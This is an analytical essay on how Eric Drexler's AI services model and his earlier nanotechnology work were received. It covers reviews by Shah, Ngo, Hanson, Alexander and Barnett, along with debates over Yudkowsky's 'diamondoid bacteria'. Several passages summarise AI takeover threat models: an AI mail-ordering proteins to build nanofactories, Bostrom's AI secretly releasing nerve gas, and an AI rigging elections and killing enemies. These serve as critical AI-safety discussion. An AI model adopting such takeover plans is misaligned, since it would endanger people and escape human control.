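Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, partly to shield researchers working on very large questions from ordinary academic pressures. FHI's website lists Drexler's *Radical Abundance* (2013) among the institute's seven books, alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It also lists his 2019 AI report as one of eight key papers on AI safety, and one of only two with a single author, the other being Bostrom's. A second AI report by Drexler, on a language for intelligent machines, appears under 2021 in FHI's *Archived Papers*. The institute therefore claimed his book on nanotechnology before it claimed his work on AI, which is the best evidence that the earlier work brought him to the institute, where he wrote the later work.

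Drexler spoke at OpenAI and DeepMind before FHI published the report, so they cannot have invited him because of its reception. According to the EA Global transcript, he had also given the talk at FHI and to rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area, usually to small groups with plenty of discussion. At DeepMind, Shane Legg said that the usual disaster stories assume "superintelligence without common sense", a comment that helped Drexler's argument.

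Drexler recalled that on another occasion a senior person at DeepMind told him one laborious step in building AI systems would always need human judgment. He replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" By his account, a DeepMind paper then showed how to automate the step. Drexler told these stories about himself to a friendly audience, but he is unlikely to have invented visits that some of his listeners could easily have checked.

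Drexler's reputation may have helped him get this access, but his Oxford post could have been enough. The institute's list of key AI safety papers also includes work by Stuart Armstrong, Owain Evans and Katja Grace, none of whom had previously written a famous book. People in this network listened to FHI researchers whether or not they were already well known. Drexler's reputation may have mattered most earlier, in getting him the freedom to spend two years on a report about machine learning, a field in which he had no background.

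Drexler does hold current roles, though some are looser than his own description suggests. He writes that he advises the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI's page *Eric Drexler* lists him as an "Affiliate" who works on both AI and molecular nanotechnology, and features none of his publications. He did sign one essay from the centre on LessWrong, arguing for AI systems built as "open agencies" instead of single opaque agents.

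The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) lists Drexler among its advisers on its *Our Team* page, which matches his own account. GovAI's page and Forethought's *Eric Drexler* both mention his post at RAND Europe, but they probably got this from him, so their agreement adds little evidence. Forethought, a research organisation, also lists him as a research affiliate, a role he leaves out of his own biography.

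Organisations can easily give out titles like "affiliate" and "adviser", which are better evidence of regard than of influence. The praise in the profiles is more revealing. CARMA's profile begins with *Engines of Creation* and *Nanosystems*, then turns to his model of AI services. Forethought describes his current AI research in its profile, but the only thing it says he is well known for is atomically precise manufacturing. A speaker biography on the effective altruism movement's website, also called *Eric Drexler*, credits his 1981 paper with establishing the field's fundamental principles.

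The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Eric Drexler* also credits him with original contributions to hypertext, distributed computing, space colonisation and the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. These organisations evidently regard nanotechnology as something to advertise when they introduce him to people interested in AI, which suggests that it did not disgrace him, at least among the people they want to reach.

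### Cotton-Barratt's reading guide

Owen Cotton-Barratt gives the fullest testimonial in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, the essay that started the argument over Drexler's forecasts. He says he has been reading Drexler on AI for more than a decade, and that Drexler, more than anyone else he knows, seems "to tap into a deep vision for how the future of technology may work". He compares the effect of reading Drexler to learning how economies work, after which a lot of science fiction felt hollow to him.

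Cotton-Barratt finds three things in Drexler's recent writing: a map of the forms that advanced AI could take, an attack on the habit of imagining a superintelligence as a person, and a strategy that Cotton-Barratt calls judo. Drexler looks for conditions in which the interests of governments and companies would push them towards good outcomes, rather than telling them how to handle AI. Cotton-Barratt is an admirer, but he points out gaps that would be large in any account of AI risk. Drexler has little to say about what happens when people want agents anyway, how far a few large companies will dominate, or how a world full of highly capable AI might go badly wrong.

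The essay never mentions nanotechnology. Cotton-Barratt bases his praise on Drexler's AI writing and, to some extent, on knowing him. They worked at the same institute, and Cotton-Barratt thinks talking to Drexler helped him, though he doubts it was strictly necessary. He says two of his own articles, one on AI takeoff and nuclear war and the other on breaking agency into its components, came from engaging with Drexler's ideas. Few other people have said in print what Drexler's AI work led them to write.

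Cotton-Barratt advises readers to finish a whole article of Drexler's before judging any part of it, return to it several times, and look for ways to reconcile it with ideas that seem to conflict with it. He thinks readers who dismiss one of Drexler's claims as obviously silly have almost always misread it. Drexler's authority helps explain this patience, which few unknown authors would get for prose that even Cotton-Barratt finds hard to read. Cotton-Barratt may well be right about the misreadings, but his advice also protects Drexler from criticism, because anyone who spots a plain mistake is supposed to suspect their own reading first.

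Cotton-Barratt doesn't give Drexler's history as a reason for this patience. One of his readers came closer to doing so, commenting that Drexler had been thinking about the subject "before it became a high friction issue".

### What a funder made of him

Open Philanthropy's inquiry gives a more detached view of how the network treated Drexler. In 2014 and 2015 the foundation, then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, investigated whether atomically precise manufacturing posed dangers that a donor could reduce. Its staff held two recorded interviews with Drexler and also interviewed his co-author Chris Phoenix, the physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, and Adam Marblestone of MIT. One of Drexler's two interviewers in January 2015 was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. AI came up mainly because atomically precise manufacturing would make computing cheap.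 Drexler estimated that it could cut the power used for a given computation by a factor of about a million.

GiveWell's resulting overview, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), relied heavily on Drexler's perspective, which GiveWell said was because so few people worked on the subject. In 2013 the Foresight Institute's income was about $814,000 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing's was $2,194. The federal nanotechnology programme was due to receive more than $1.5 billion in 2015, but it had no focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing.

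The overview also adopted a distinction of Drexler's that helped his case. In 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering had reported seeing no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such nanoscale machines were possible. The overview replied that this criticism seemed to concern the small, mobile assemblers of *Engines of Creation*, and that it was unclear whether it applied to factories. Drexler had told the foundation that people sometimes mistook criticism of one idea for criticism of the other. The overview's reply is fair but limited, and a funder with less respect for him might have treated the academies' report as settling the question.

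The foundation did not take Drexler's word on whether the technology was feasible even in principle. GiveWell found no scientific consensus on that question, and noted that nobody interviewed had called the letters between Drexler and Smalley conclusive. Drexler and Phoenix thought a version that could change society might be possible within ten years, given heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer.

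Drexler and Jones also disagreed about why progress was slow. Drexler blamed the lack of consensus, while Jones mostly blamed the difficulty of the science. The overview reported both opinions and expressed high uncertainty. It listed possible uses for a donor's money, such as meetings to seek agreement on feasibility, but didn't recommend any of them.

Nick Beckstead, who wrote the overview, disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at FHI. This may account for some of the courtesy, though he also consulted Jones and Moriarty, two of Drexler's better-informed critics. The funder treated Drexler as the leading expert on a technology that might not be feasible. It did not ask for his opinion on AI, so the inquiry doesn't show how the same people rated him on that subject.

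### Whether rejection raised his standing

A stronger version of the view is that official rejection made some readers think more highly of Drexler, because they believed the federal nanotechnology programme, the NNI, had treated him unfairly. Nobody seems to argue this outright. J. Storrs Hall, Adam Keiper and Glenn Reynolds all argued in some form that he had been wronged, but none of them claimed that this had added to his authority. It is also possible to think Drexler was wronged without accepting his ideas. Jones thinks American scientists treated him unfairly, but still doesn't believe in the machines Drexler proposed.

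The LessWrong historian of extinction fears comes closest to this view. This writer sees a striking parallel between the arguments against nanotechnology and those against human-level AI, since the first seem to rule out living cells and the second human brains, both of which already exist. Someone who accepts the parallel, and who remembers experts dismissing AI, might count Smalley's dismissal in Drexler's favour. But the writer uses the parallel to defend nanotechnology and says nothing there about Drexler's judgment on AI. Nor does the writer fully accept that the programme was stolen. The writer thinks Hall's claim that charlatans took the money only raises another question, because a government that understood what it was paying for would hardly have let the money go to waste.

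The profiles of Drexler at CARMA, GovAI and Forethought don't mention Smalley or the NNI, and neither does the one he wrote himself. If his rejection were a credential, these organisations would have a reason to mention it. He may have gained private sympathy that never reached print, but sympathy over a lost dispute about chemistry isn't a reason to trust him about AI.

Exclusion may also have preserved Drexler's authority by limiting the number of other experts. A funded programme in molecular manufacturing would have trained dozens of specialists, some of whom would have corrected or overtaken him. Without one, a foundation that wanted to understand the subject thirty years after his first book still had to begin with him. This is an inference from the shortage of other experts that the 2015 overview describes. It concerns his standing in nanotechnology, which would have helped his AI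 work only indirectly, by keeping him in contact with people who were becoming interested in AI.

### Admirers from before the disputes

Much of the respect for Drexler predates the disputes, so they cannot have caused it. In 1999, MIT Technology Review already described an "ever-widening circle of believers" around him, though it also reported that he had largely failed to win over mainstream scientists. George Whitesides, one of the doubters, said Drexler deserved credit for being willing to imagine the kind of world he described.

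Some of the people who later built the rationalist community came out of that circle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, discovered Drexler's ideas through a book about cryonicists and space enthusiasts, and went on to discuss nanotechnology on the Extropians' mailing list. At first he feared nanoweapons so much that he wanted to hurry the arrival of a superintelligent AI that could protect humanity from them. He later decided that the AI was the greater danger. A participant in another LessWrong discussion suggested that the site needed an introduction to nanotechnology for everyone who hadn't read *Engines of Creation* at twelve and *Nanosystems* at twenty. People who had grown up with those books did not need a dispute in a chemistry magazine to form an opinion of Drexler.

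This is a serious problem for the claim that the disputes raised his standing, which would require his admirers to have thought more of him after 2003 than before. Nobody recorded their opinions at either date. The problem does much less harm to the modest claim that the disputes failed to destroy his standing in these circles, and loyalty would even help to explain why they failed. But it makes his admirers' attention weaker evidence that his work on AI is good, because someone might read a report on AI only because its author thrilled them at twelve.

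Drexler's loyal readers did not always agree with him. Yudkowsky, probably the most influential of the early readers, disagrees with him about the danger from AI. On LessWrong, a specialist in scanning tunnelling microscopy described giving a talk on why Drexler's designs were unrealistic. The specialist expected the nanotechnology of the foreseeable future to run on molecular ratchets in warm, wet conditions, a view Smalley might have shared.

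Other readers show no sign of having come to Drexler through nanotechnology. One, replying to Cotton-Barratt, had just recommended Drexler's work to someone trying to keep AI under control by dividing up its tasks. This reader said that *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* had changed their thinking about existential risk from AI more than anything since the release of ChatGPT, and marvelled that people could read the whole blog in an afternoon. They praised Drexler for reasoning from first principles and did not mention assemblers, Smalley or the federal programme in their reply.

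## The view that readers judged his AI work on other grounds

Most people who have published an opinion of Drexler's AI work wrote about AI, as Cotton-Barratt's grateful reader did, and gave nanotechnology a sentence or two at most. On a third view, they did so because nanotechnology had little effect on their opinions. Readers of the 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, asked whether Drexler's argument was right, struggled with his prose, and later compared his forecasts with the AI systems that companies built.

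### Whether services would lose to agents

On 8 January 2019 Rohin Shah (2019), an AI safety researcher, posted a summary of the 210-page report on LessWrong, where much of the early debate took place. Shah agreed with Drexler that a broad set of services would arrive before any superintelligent agent, because structured systems usually come sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a unified agent to do better at most tasks once someone could build one.

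Shah based this on the recent history of machine learning. Engineers used to split a hard task such as translation into stages and build a component for each. In end-to-end training, a single network learns the whole task, including the intermediate stages. Shah wrote that this approach had already prevailed in computer vision and language and seemed to be prevailing in robotics.

Drexler's case rested partly on specialisation. Shah gave the example that engineers who optimise a vehicle hard for speed end up with a racing car, while those who optimise for carrying passengers end up with a bus. In emails that Shah posted with his permission, Drexler also argued that people believed agents would be more flexible or efficient because of "an illusion of simplicity". He said that an all-purpose agent must contain the machinery for all its tasks, and that treating it as a single unit doesn't remove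 that machinery. This is a good point about complexity, but Shah had claimed that training would find a better arrangement than engineers would, not that a unified system would be simple inside.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. He also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, a company would save money by building them once, in a system that learns new tasks quickly, and that system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

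Ngo accepted that advanced AI might have separate parts, but he doubted that people would choose or understand them. He wrote that if a module need not do a specific, known task, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would still be unsafe in all the usual ways. Peter McCluskey reached a similar view three years later in *QNR Prospects* (2022), a review of Drexler's next long paper on AI. He thought the serious disagreement was about whether machines would create modules that nobody can read or people would help to design them.

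Ngo also thought safety researchers should concentrate on unified agents even if services came first. He considered agents much more likely to cause a catastrophe, so a small proportional cut in their risk could achieve more than a large cut in the risk from services. For example, cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine-tenths removes four and a half. He was less confident of this argument than of his others, and he still valued the services model as a research agenda.

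Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, criticised a different part of the report in the comments under Shah's summary. Drexler expected responsible people to have a period of "unopposed preparation", in which they could use superintelligent services to build defences before anyone made a dangerous agent. Dai asked why there would be any such period, since someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and give both access to the internet. Shah defended Drexler at length, but eventually agreed that the report's arguments on this point were not strong enough to convince everyone.

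McCluskey was slightly more hopeful in *Drexler on AI Risk*. He considered an AI system asked to cure cancer. Drexler wanted people to break such a task into narrower ones and check each, which McCluskey thought might delay a cure by hours or months. He expected most people to accept that delay in return for safety, but found the example "close enough to be unsettling". He was about 50 per cent confident that Drexler's approach, with a normal degree of vigilance, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

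In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson answered all three reviewers. He compared their fear of one all-powerful agent to Marx and Engels's prediction that a few giant firms would run the economy. Economists have studied why that didn't happen. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination or when a contract with a supplier would be hard to write, and to buy it otherwise. Hanson expected the same considerations to limit the size of AI services, and he complained that people who worry about AI risk too often ignore what we have already learned from software and business.

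His analogy is useful but has a weak point. Firms stop growing partly because employees have their own interests and managers can't watch everyone. Copies of a single AI model may not have separate interests at all, and software could make them easier to monitor.

Hanson also objected to judging ideas by the people who hold them. McCluskey had wondered whether critics underestimated Drexler's model because decentralised systems are hard to picture, but doubted this because Yudkowsky and Bostrom didn't seem prone to that mistake about markets. Hanson called it "crazy cultish" to put much weight on two particular people's ability to resist bias. In discussing Drexler's past, he traced the model to "agoric computing", a 1988 proposal by Drexler and Mark Miller for software made of small modules that have their own resources and property rights and provide services to one another. If he is right,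 the services model comes partly from software work that Drexler did before any of the nanotechnology disputes.

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the report that August in *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He found Drexler's position so sensible that he worried that he hadn't thought of it when he read Bostrom's book in 2014. His doubts resembled Shah's and Ngo's. He asked, for instance, whether anyone can separate thinking from agency for long, since even animals' perception involves choosing where to direct attention, and an AI that could choose what to study might overtake one that couldn't. He reached no firm conclusion.

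Several of Alexander's readers told him that the subject wasn't new. One pointed out that people on LessWrong had argued since at least 2012 about "tool AI", which only answers requests, and "agent AI", which acts. Others thought Hanson had already made similar points. Alexander decided that combining the two older discussions gave more or less Drexler's thesis, "minus some polish". The report probably got less attention as a result, because readers who thought they had settled the question years earlier had little reason to read 210 pages about it.

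### Complaints about the writing

Alexander also complained that the report's claims "start sounding the same after a while". Shah later said he had read it three or four times because he had "a lot of trouble understanding it". When Dai asked whether he now understood Drexler's position, Shah doubted that he would ever be able to say yes with confidence. He had discussed the report with Drexler and read earlier drafts, so readers who had done neither were likely to find it harder to understand.

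Dai also complained about the report's content. Drexler had written to him that two problems Dai raised, about how AI might worsen human weaknesses, were "critically important". Dai found only three short paragraphs on such problems in the finished report, and thought they were there before he raised the matter. Years later, a participant in the 2019 discussion wrote on LessWrong that Drexler ignores important questions even when others raise them with him, and called this inexplicable. Cotton-Barratt guessed in reply that Drexler may think other people are better placed to answer such questions, and may find them a distraction from what he is trying to get across.

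In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Cotton-Barratt lists several of the unanswered questions, including which effects of AI will come first and what technical or policy work would help most. He once hoped other writers could put Drexler's ideas into plainer language for different audiences, but now thinks readers need to work the ideas out again for themselves. Few people will do that for any author, which would limit Drexler's readership even if he had never written about nanotechnology.

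The harshest criticism of his style concerned a recent overview of his blog series, which Cotton-Barratt had at first recommended as a starting point. A LessWrong commenter thought it read like "AI slop" and reported that a detection tool had flagged much of it as machine-written. Another went through it sentence by sentence, finding truisms, large metaphors and unsupported claims. This commenter called Drexler's statement that optimisation means minimising resource use flatly false, since a salesman wants to maximise sales. The statement is false in general. Drexler had made a narrower point in 2019, that strong optimisation discourages waste when a task has limits and resource use is penalised, but someone who read only the overview could hardly have known that.

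Drexler disclosed in a note at the end of the overview that he had built the series first, that Anthropic's Claude had then picked out and summarised its core ideas, and that he had steered the revisions and edited the result. The commenters were therefore largely right about the drafting, though the ideas came from Drexler's own series. One of the critics accepted that the overview wasn't typical of Drexler's writing. Cotton-Barratt took the complaints as good evidence that newcomers should start elsewhere and changed his recommendation.

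These complaints suggest another reason why Drexler's work on nanotechnology and AI might have been received similarly. In 2003, chemists wanted him to work through a reaction in detail, and he referred them to his book. The LessWrong critics wanted him to explain how things would work, and he used metaphors instead. If his preference for abstract description put readers off both times, the two receptions could be alike without the first having caused the second.

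### How the forecasts fared

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. Four years later, Drexler (2023) reassessed most of the report's forty sections in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He thought the general model fitted "quite well", although large language models had turned out very different from anything he had expected.

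Drexler was clearly right about some things. He had predicted that AI systems would learn what people approve and disapprove of from large collections of text, as language models do. He had also argued that a system can know a great deal about the world and still do only the task it is given, as a translation program does. But he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and instead a single general model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialising easier.

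Drexler conceded that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his claim that a unified agent would be more complicated to build. In 2023 he still believed, as the report had maintained, that such agents offer no compelling value, but he now thought that people might be able to build them more directly than he had expected, and probably would. These were real concessions, but in much of the rest of his review he remarks that current practice agreed with the report, which is weak evidence when the claims are abstract and the author is judging his own work.

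Matthew Barnett was less satisfied with the report in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023). He read it as describing developers who train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest. He thought Drexler had missed foundation models, the large general models that developers train once and then adapt cheaply to many uses.

Barnett used invented costs to show why this matters. In his example, automating any task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to make and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but a hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion separately and about $1.1 trillion with the general model. Companies using the general model would go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything, and only a few firms could afford to make one. Barnett saw this as the opposite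 of Hanson's prediction. He thought the core of Drexler's model might still hold, because smaller, specialised versions of a general model are cheaper to run.

Some readers defended Drexler in the comments on the LessWrong copy of Barnett's post. One pointed to a section of the report on combining narrow goals with broad knowledge. Another remembered Drexler saying that he could easily imagine all the services running on one floor of DeepMind's building, so he had never ruled out that a few companies would dominate. Barnett had acknowledged that his picture might not be what Drexler intended. Even a careful, admiring reader came away with that picture, which is consistent with the complaints about the prose.

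Barnett's main critic thought he had been too kind to Drexler. The critic argued that every copy of GPT-4 was identical, with nearly the same values and memories, so the copies were closer to a single agent than to Drexler's economy of separate services. The critic added that three big companies had three big models, and judged a scenario that Yudkowsky posted on Facebook in 2017 to be "more prophetic". Barnett replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service and didn't plot with its copies, and that much of Yudkowsky's scenario, such as a hidden agent taking over during training, looked unrealistic. The critic answered that companies sold language models as services mainly for business reasons and that the trend was towards agents, and suggested that they make bets and look again in two years.

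The same critic gave Drexler "significant credit" for having forecast for many years that a singularity, a point at which technological change becomes explosively fast, would come in 2026. On the EA Forum, another commenter later held his forecasts for 2026 against him. His forecasts could evidently help or hurt his reputation, depending on which date a reader had in mind.

Another participant in the LessWrong thread warned against listing Drexler's hits and misses at all, arguing that a forecast deserves credit only if other people would have got it wrong. By that standard, expecting AI to keep using deep learning deserved little credit. Barnett agreed, and added that people rarely make predictions clear enough to score.

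In *Links For February 2024* (2024), Alexander wrote that the report was among the works of AI futurism that had "aged the best" in the era of language models, and he gave Drexler a lot of credit for it. The comment is one item in a long list of links, and he didn't explain it. Still, he had been undecided in 2019 and became more favourable after seeing what companies built, which suggests that he judged Drexler's forecasts by their results. The timing also favoured Drexler, because most people then used language models much like a service, typing a question and getting an answer.

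By 2026 models often work as agents, alone or in teams, and Drexler's record looks more mixed. According to Ngo's summary, Drexler expected little demand for unified systems that carry out large tasks by themselves, because services would do as well or better. Demand turned out to be strong. Dai's question about connecting a planner to something that carries out its plans also proved relevant, since people were already trying to make GPT-4 act autonomously in 2023.

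Drexler's forecast still looks partly right. An agent with a set job is closer to a service than to a machine pursuing an open-ended goal, and a team of agents with different roles somewhat resembles the organised systems he recommends, though less so if they all run on the same model, as they may. In 2019 McCluskey suggested that if developers had to give their systems broad goals to compete, it would be a sign that something was wrong with Drexler's model. The spread of agents alone doesn't show that this has happened, because an agent can work for a long time on a narrow task. Overall, Shah's expectation that unified systems would come to outperform separate services has held up better than Drexler's doubt that anyone would need them.

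### Ten responses compared

The table below compares nine posts and one comment. The 2019 posts come from the reading list in the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on the model, *Comprehensive AI Services*, and from links between the responses. The later posts each give an overall opinion of the report or of Drexler's other AI writing. The comment, from the discussion under Cotton-Barratt's guide, is included because it is the clearest case of someone using nanotechnology against Drexler. Including it favours the opposing view, since the table leaves out dozens of comments that don't mention nanotechnology. The table also omits Drexler's review of his own report.

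| Response | Date | Verdict | Mentions nanotechnology? | For or against him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | January 2019 | Services will come first, but unified agents will do better later | No | – |
| Ngo | January 2019 | Important ideas, doubtful conclusions | Yes | Neither |
| McCluskey | January 2019 | Partly persuaded | Yes | Neither |
| Hanson | February 2019 | Largely favourable | Yes | Neither |
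| Alexander | August 2019 | Favourable but undecided | No | – |
| McCluskey, on the later paper | July 2022 | Favourable, unsure how much is new | No | – |
| Barnett | 2023 | The core may stand, but the model needs updating | No | – |
| Alexander | February 2024 | Has aged among the best | No | – |
| Cotton-Barratt | By February 2026 | Very valuable, hard to read | No | – |
| EA Forum commenter | After the guide | Earlier forecasts too poor to trust him now | Yes | Against |

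Four of the ten readers mention nanotechnology, and only the commenter holds it against Drexler. Hanson's mention mostly repeats McCluskey's, so the two are not independent. None of the ten refers to Smalley or the federal programme, and only McCluskey brings up grey goo. Readers' verdicts also don't correspond to whether they mention nanotechnology. Ngo, a sceptic, and Hanson, a supporter, both mention it, while Shah makes one of the main arguments against the services model without it.

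McCluskey's 2022 post is a good example of a reader judging the work itself. Drexler's paper proposed combining neural networks with the explicit structures of older, symbolic AI, so that machines could store knowledge in a form richer than ordinary text. McCluskey spent months on the post and warned that he was at the limit of his understanding. He compared the idea's likely value to that of the subroutine, a reusable block of code that made large programs easier to manage. But he couldn't tell whether Drexler had thought of something new or collected ideas that other researchers were about to reach.

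The table represents only eight people, because McCluskey and Alexander each appear twice. They wrote on blogs and forums with overlapping readers, and most of the eight already took the future of AI seriously. The table shows how such people judged Drexler once they had decided to write about him.

### Readers who never wrote a review

People who dismissed Drexler because of nanotechnology had little reason to read his AI report or write about it, so the table would omit the people who matter most to the opposing view.

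Some invented numbers illustrate how serious the problem could be. Suppose 200 potential reviewers heard about the report, and 80 of them ignored it because they associated Drexler with nanobots. Suppose also that one in 20 of the other 120 wrote something about it, compared with one in 200 of those who ignored it. The expected number of responses would be six from the 120 and 0.4 from the 80. The published responses would show almost no sign of nanotechnology's effect, even though it had led two-fifths of the potential reviewers to ignore the report.

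Before publishing his 2019 post, Alexander sent it to a few people who disagreed with Drexler and hadn't written reviews. They told him they still thought Bostrom was right and that superintelligent agents were more likely than superintelligent services. Many mentioned an essay by the writer Gwern on why tool AIs tend to become agent AIs, or a post by Yudkowsky on the same subject. As Alexander reports them, their reasons were all about AI. But he might have left out a rude remark about nanotechnology, and the people he consulted on a post about AI risk were likely to care about the details.

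Comments are also worth checking, because a dismissive reader can write one in a few minutes without finishing the report. The long thread under Barnett's post includes people who thought Drexler had been badly wrong, yet none of them mentioned nanotechnology. The EA Forum commenter shows that someone who holds the old forecasts against Drexler may well say so. If many people who follow these forums shared that attitude, such comments should be more common. People who don't follow the forums wouldn't comment, whatever they thought of him.

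There are also a few signs that the AI work got less attention than it might have. One commenter on Shah's summary had long thought Drexler's contribution valuable and neglected. But Drexler was partly responsible for that. Dai recalled that a draft had circulated semi-privately before publication and that Drexler apparently didn't want the public to know it existed.

Some years before the review, Drexler told Alexander that his work was getting "a mixed reception". Alexander doesn't give a reason, and he may not have asked for one. The reactions at that stage presumably came from people who had heard Drexler speak or had seen a draft, so the remark doesn't show how many others had declined to hear him or read his work.

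## What comparisons with other writers and audiences show

The three views differ on how readers would have received Drexler's AI report if Smalley had never attacked him and Congress had never dropped its study. Readers would have received it more warmly if the disputes made him seem marginal, less patiently if the disputes gave him authority, and much the same way if they judged the report on other grounds. This can't be tested directly. The nearest substitute is to compare Drexler with other people who wrote about both nanotechnology and AI, and to compare groups of readers who knew different things about him.

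### Nick Bostrom's larger public

Bostrom, Drexler's colleague at Oxford, also took molecular nanotechnology seriously. In a 2002 paper he ranked the ways humanity might suddenly die out by how likely he thought they were. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence, and listed grey goo separately, further down. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he suggested that an AI might secretly spread tiny factories across the globe and have them all release nerve gas or mosquito-like robots at once.

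Such passages did not keep readers away. Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), a two-part introduction for a general audience, opens its second part with a quotation from Bostrom. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski attacked Bostrom's argument in a conference talk, *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He said it needed an answer because Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many Silicon Valley investors found it persuasive.

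Bostrom's example suggests that believing in nanotechnology did not in itself disqualify a writer on AI, since he could believe in something like Drexler's machines, and even use them in an argument, and still reach a very large public. It leaves open whether Drexler's public dispute with Smalley hurt the reception of his AI work, because Smalley never attacked Bostrom and most chemists had no reason to know who Bostrom was.

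Several other factors could explain the gap in reception between Bostrom's book and Drexler's report. Oxford University Press sold the book to general readers, while the Future of Humanity Institute published the report itself, as a technical document. The book also came out earlier, when there were few others on the subject.

Bostrom also had better stories. In the most famous, which Garfinkel (2018) retells in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a factory owner tells a superintelligent machine to maximise paperclip production, and it takes over the world's resources to do so. Drexler's report has nothing as easy to repeat. A commenter on *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* praised him for painting "a highly legible and compelling vision", but Shah and Cotton-Barratt both found him hard to read.

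The difference between Bostrom's thesis and Drexler's may have mattered most. Bostrom warned that a single machine might end human history, and Drexler replied that AI didn't have to take the form of a single machine. Drexler's own career suggests that alarming claims get more attention than reassuring ones. His few paragraphs about grey goo in 1986 became far better known than the paper in which he and Phoenix took back much of that warning.

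Garfinkel gave his talk at the same London conference where Drexler presented his model in 2018. He complained that the published case for an AI catastrophe was still mostly Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, and that hardly anyone had written a careful criticism of it. He also questioned the assumption that one system would suddenly leap far ahead of all the others, and recommended Katja Grace and Paul Christiano on that point. Drexler's report came out about two months later and was the kind of long criticism Garfinkel had found missing. That alone could explain why people in this small field read it, regardless of how well known Drexler was.

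### Eliezer Yudkowsky's nanobots

Yudkowsky is a harder test case than Bostrom, because nanotechnology is prominent in his best-known accounts of how an AI could defeat humanity. In one version, the AI orders a few proteins by mail, uses them to build a crude molecular factory, and quickly advances to much more powerful machines.

In 2013 a LessWrong user called leplen wrote a post, *For FAI*, asking whether stories like this did more harm than good. FAI is short for "friendly AI", an older term for AI that is safe for people. leplen was finishing a doctorate in computational materials science and felt nervous about showing such writing to colleagues.

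leplen thought the nanobots were unnecessary, because an AI slightly cleverer than a typical human leader could take power by making friends, rigging elections and killing its enemies. Adding nanotechnology also made the story less probable, since two speculative technologies are less likely than one. Worst of all, it put off physicists, who notice when an explanation skips the physics. leplen would have dismissed the whole movement as "soft science fiction" on meeting the nanobots before its better arguments.

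Yudkowsky answered that the standard reference was *Nanosystems* and that people had already had this discussion. leplen replied that the point might be settled for Yudkowsky but not for his audience. Other commenters objected that leplen had called the idea unsupported and then, when Yudkowsky cited support, fell back on an argument about public relations. leplen had read only the first chapters of Drexler's thesis, so the complaint was fair, but it left the question about credibility unanswered.

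A better defence was that nanotechnology is only an example, and that an AI needs just one technology of similar power. Suppose there are twelve such technologies, including nanotechnology, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93 per cent. Without nanotechnology it is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91 per cent. The real technologies would not be independent, but on this reasoning someone who rejects nanobots has little reason to feel safer about AI. leplen worried that some readers would give up before they reached this argument.

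Smalley also came up, ten years after his letters to Drexler. leplen called him "the canonical white haired Nobel Laureate" on the other side. Others replied that he had refuted a machine Drexler never proposed, and that the National Research Council had not treated his criticism as decisive. One commenter thought Drexler's doctorate "fishy" because it came from MIT's Media Lab and not from a science or engineering department. People discussing AI could evidently still draw on the old dispute, but they used it against nanotechnology and Yudkowsky's scenario, six years before Drexler published his report on AI services.

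### The "diamondoid bacteria" investigation

Yudkowsky later called his nanobots "diamondoid bacteria". They would run on sunlight, build copies of themselves from elements in the air, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer. titotal (2023), a pseudonymous computational physicist, investigated the idea on the EA Forum in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. titotal found no scientific paper that used the phrase and traced its first appearance online to a tweet by Yudkowsky in September 2021. titotal warned that readers who looked up the phrase would conclude that Yudkowsky was making things up. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism, had already called the phrase "patently ridiculous" and cited it as a reason to dismiss AI risk.

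titotal then asked how far anyone had got with building diamond-like structures by mechanosynthesis. Freitas and Merkle had led a collaboration that aimed to have working nanofactories by 2030, and in one paper they simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Bonding the pair to the surface releases about 3 electronvolts of energy. Pulling the tool away takes about 5 electronvolts, and the atoms would reach a lower energy by coming off with the tool than by staying behind. In the simulation, the better of two designs failed four times out of five. This is very close to Smalley's sticky-fingers problem. A later paper reported that a more advanced simulation worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

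The collaboration had only one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at Nottingham. He told titotal that the team had spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface, so they moved to silicon, which is much easier to prepare. They made a tiny mechanical switch with silicon. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least sixty years away at the current rate of research.

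That guess depends on who does the research. One commenter, who was more optimistic than titotal, thought the relevant question was what a million superintelligent machines could achieve in a few years. The commenter put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at around 50 per cent, but gave diamond-like machines only about 5 per cent. titotal replied that AI would still have to wait for experiments, equipment and samples. Neither could offer much evidence.

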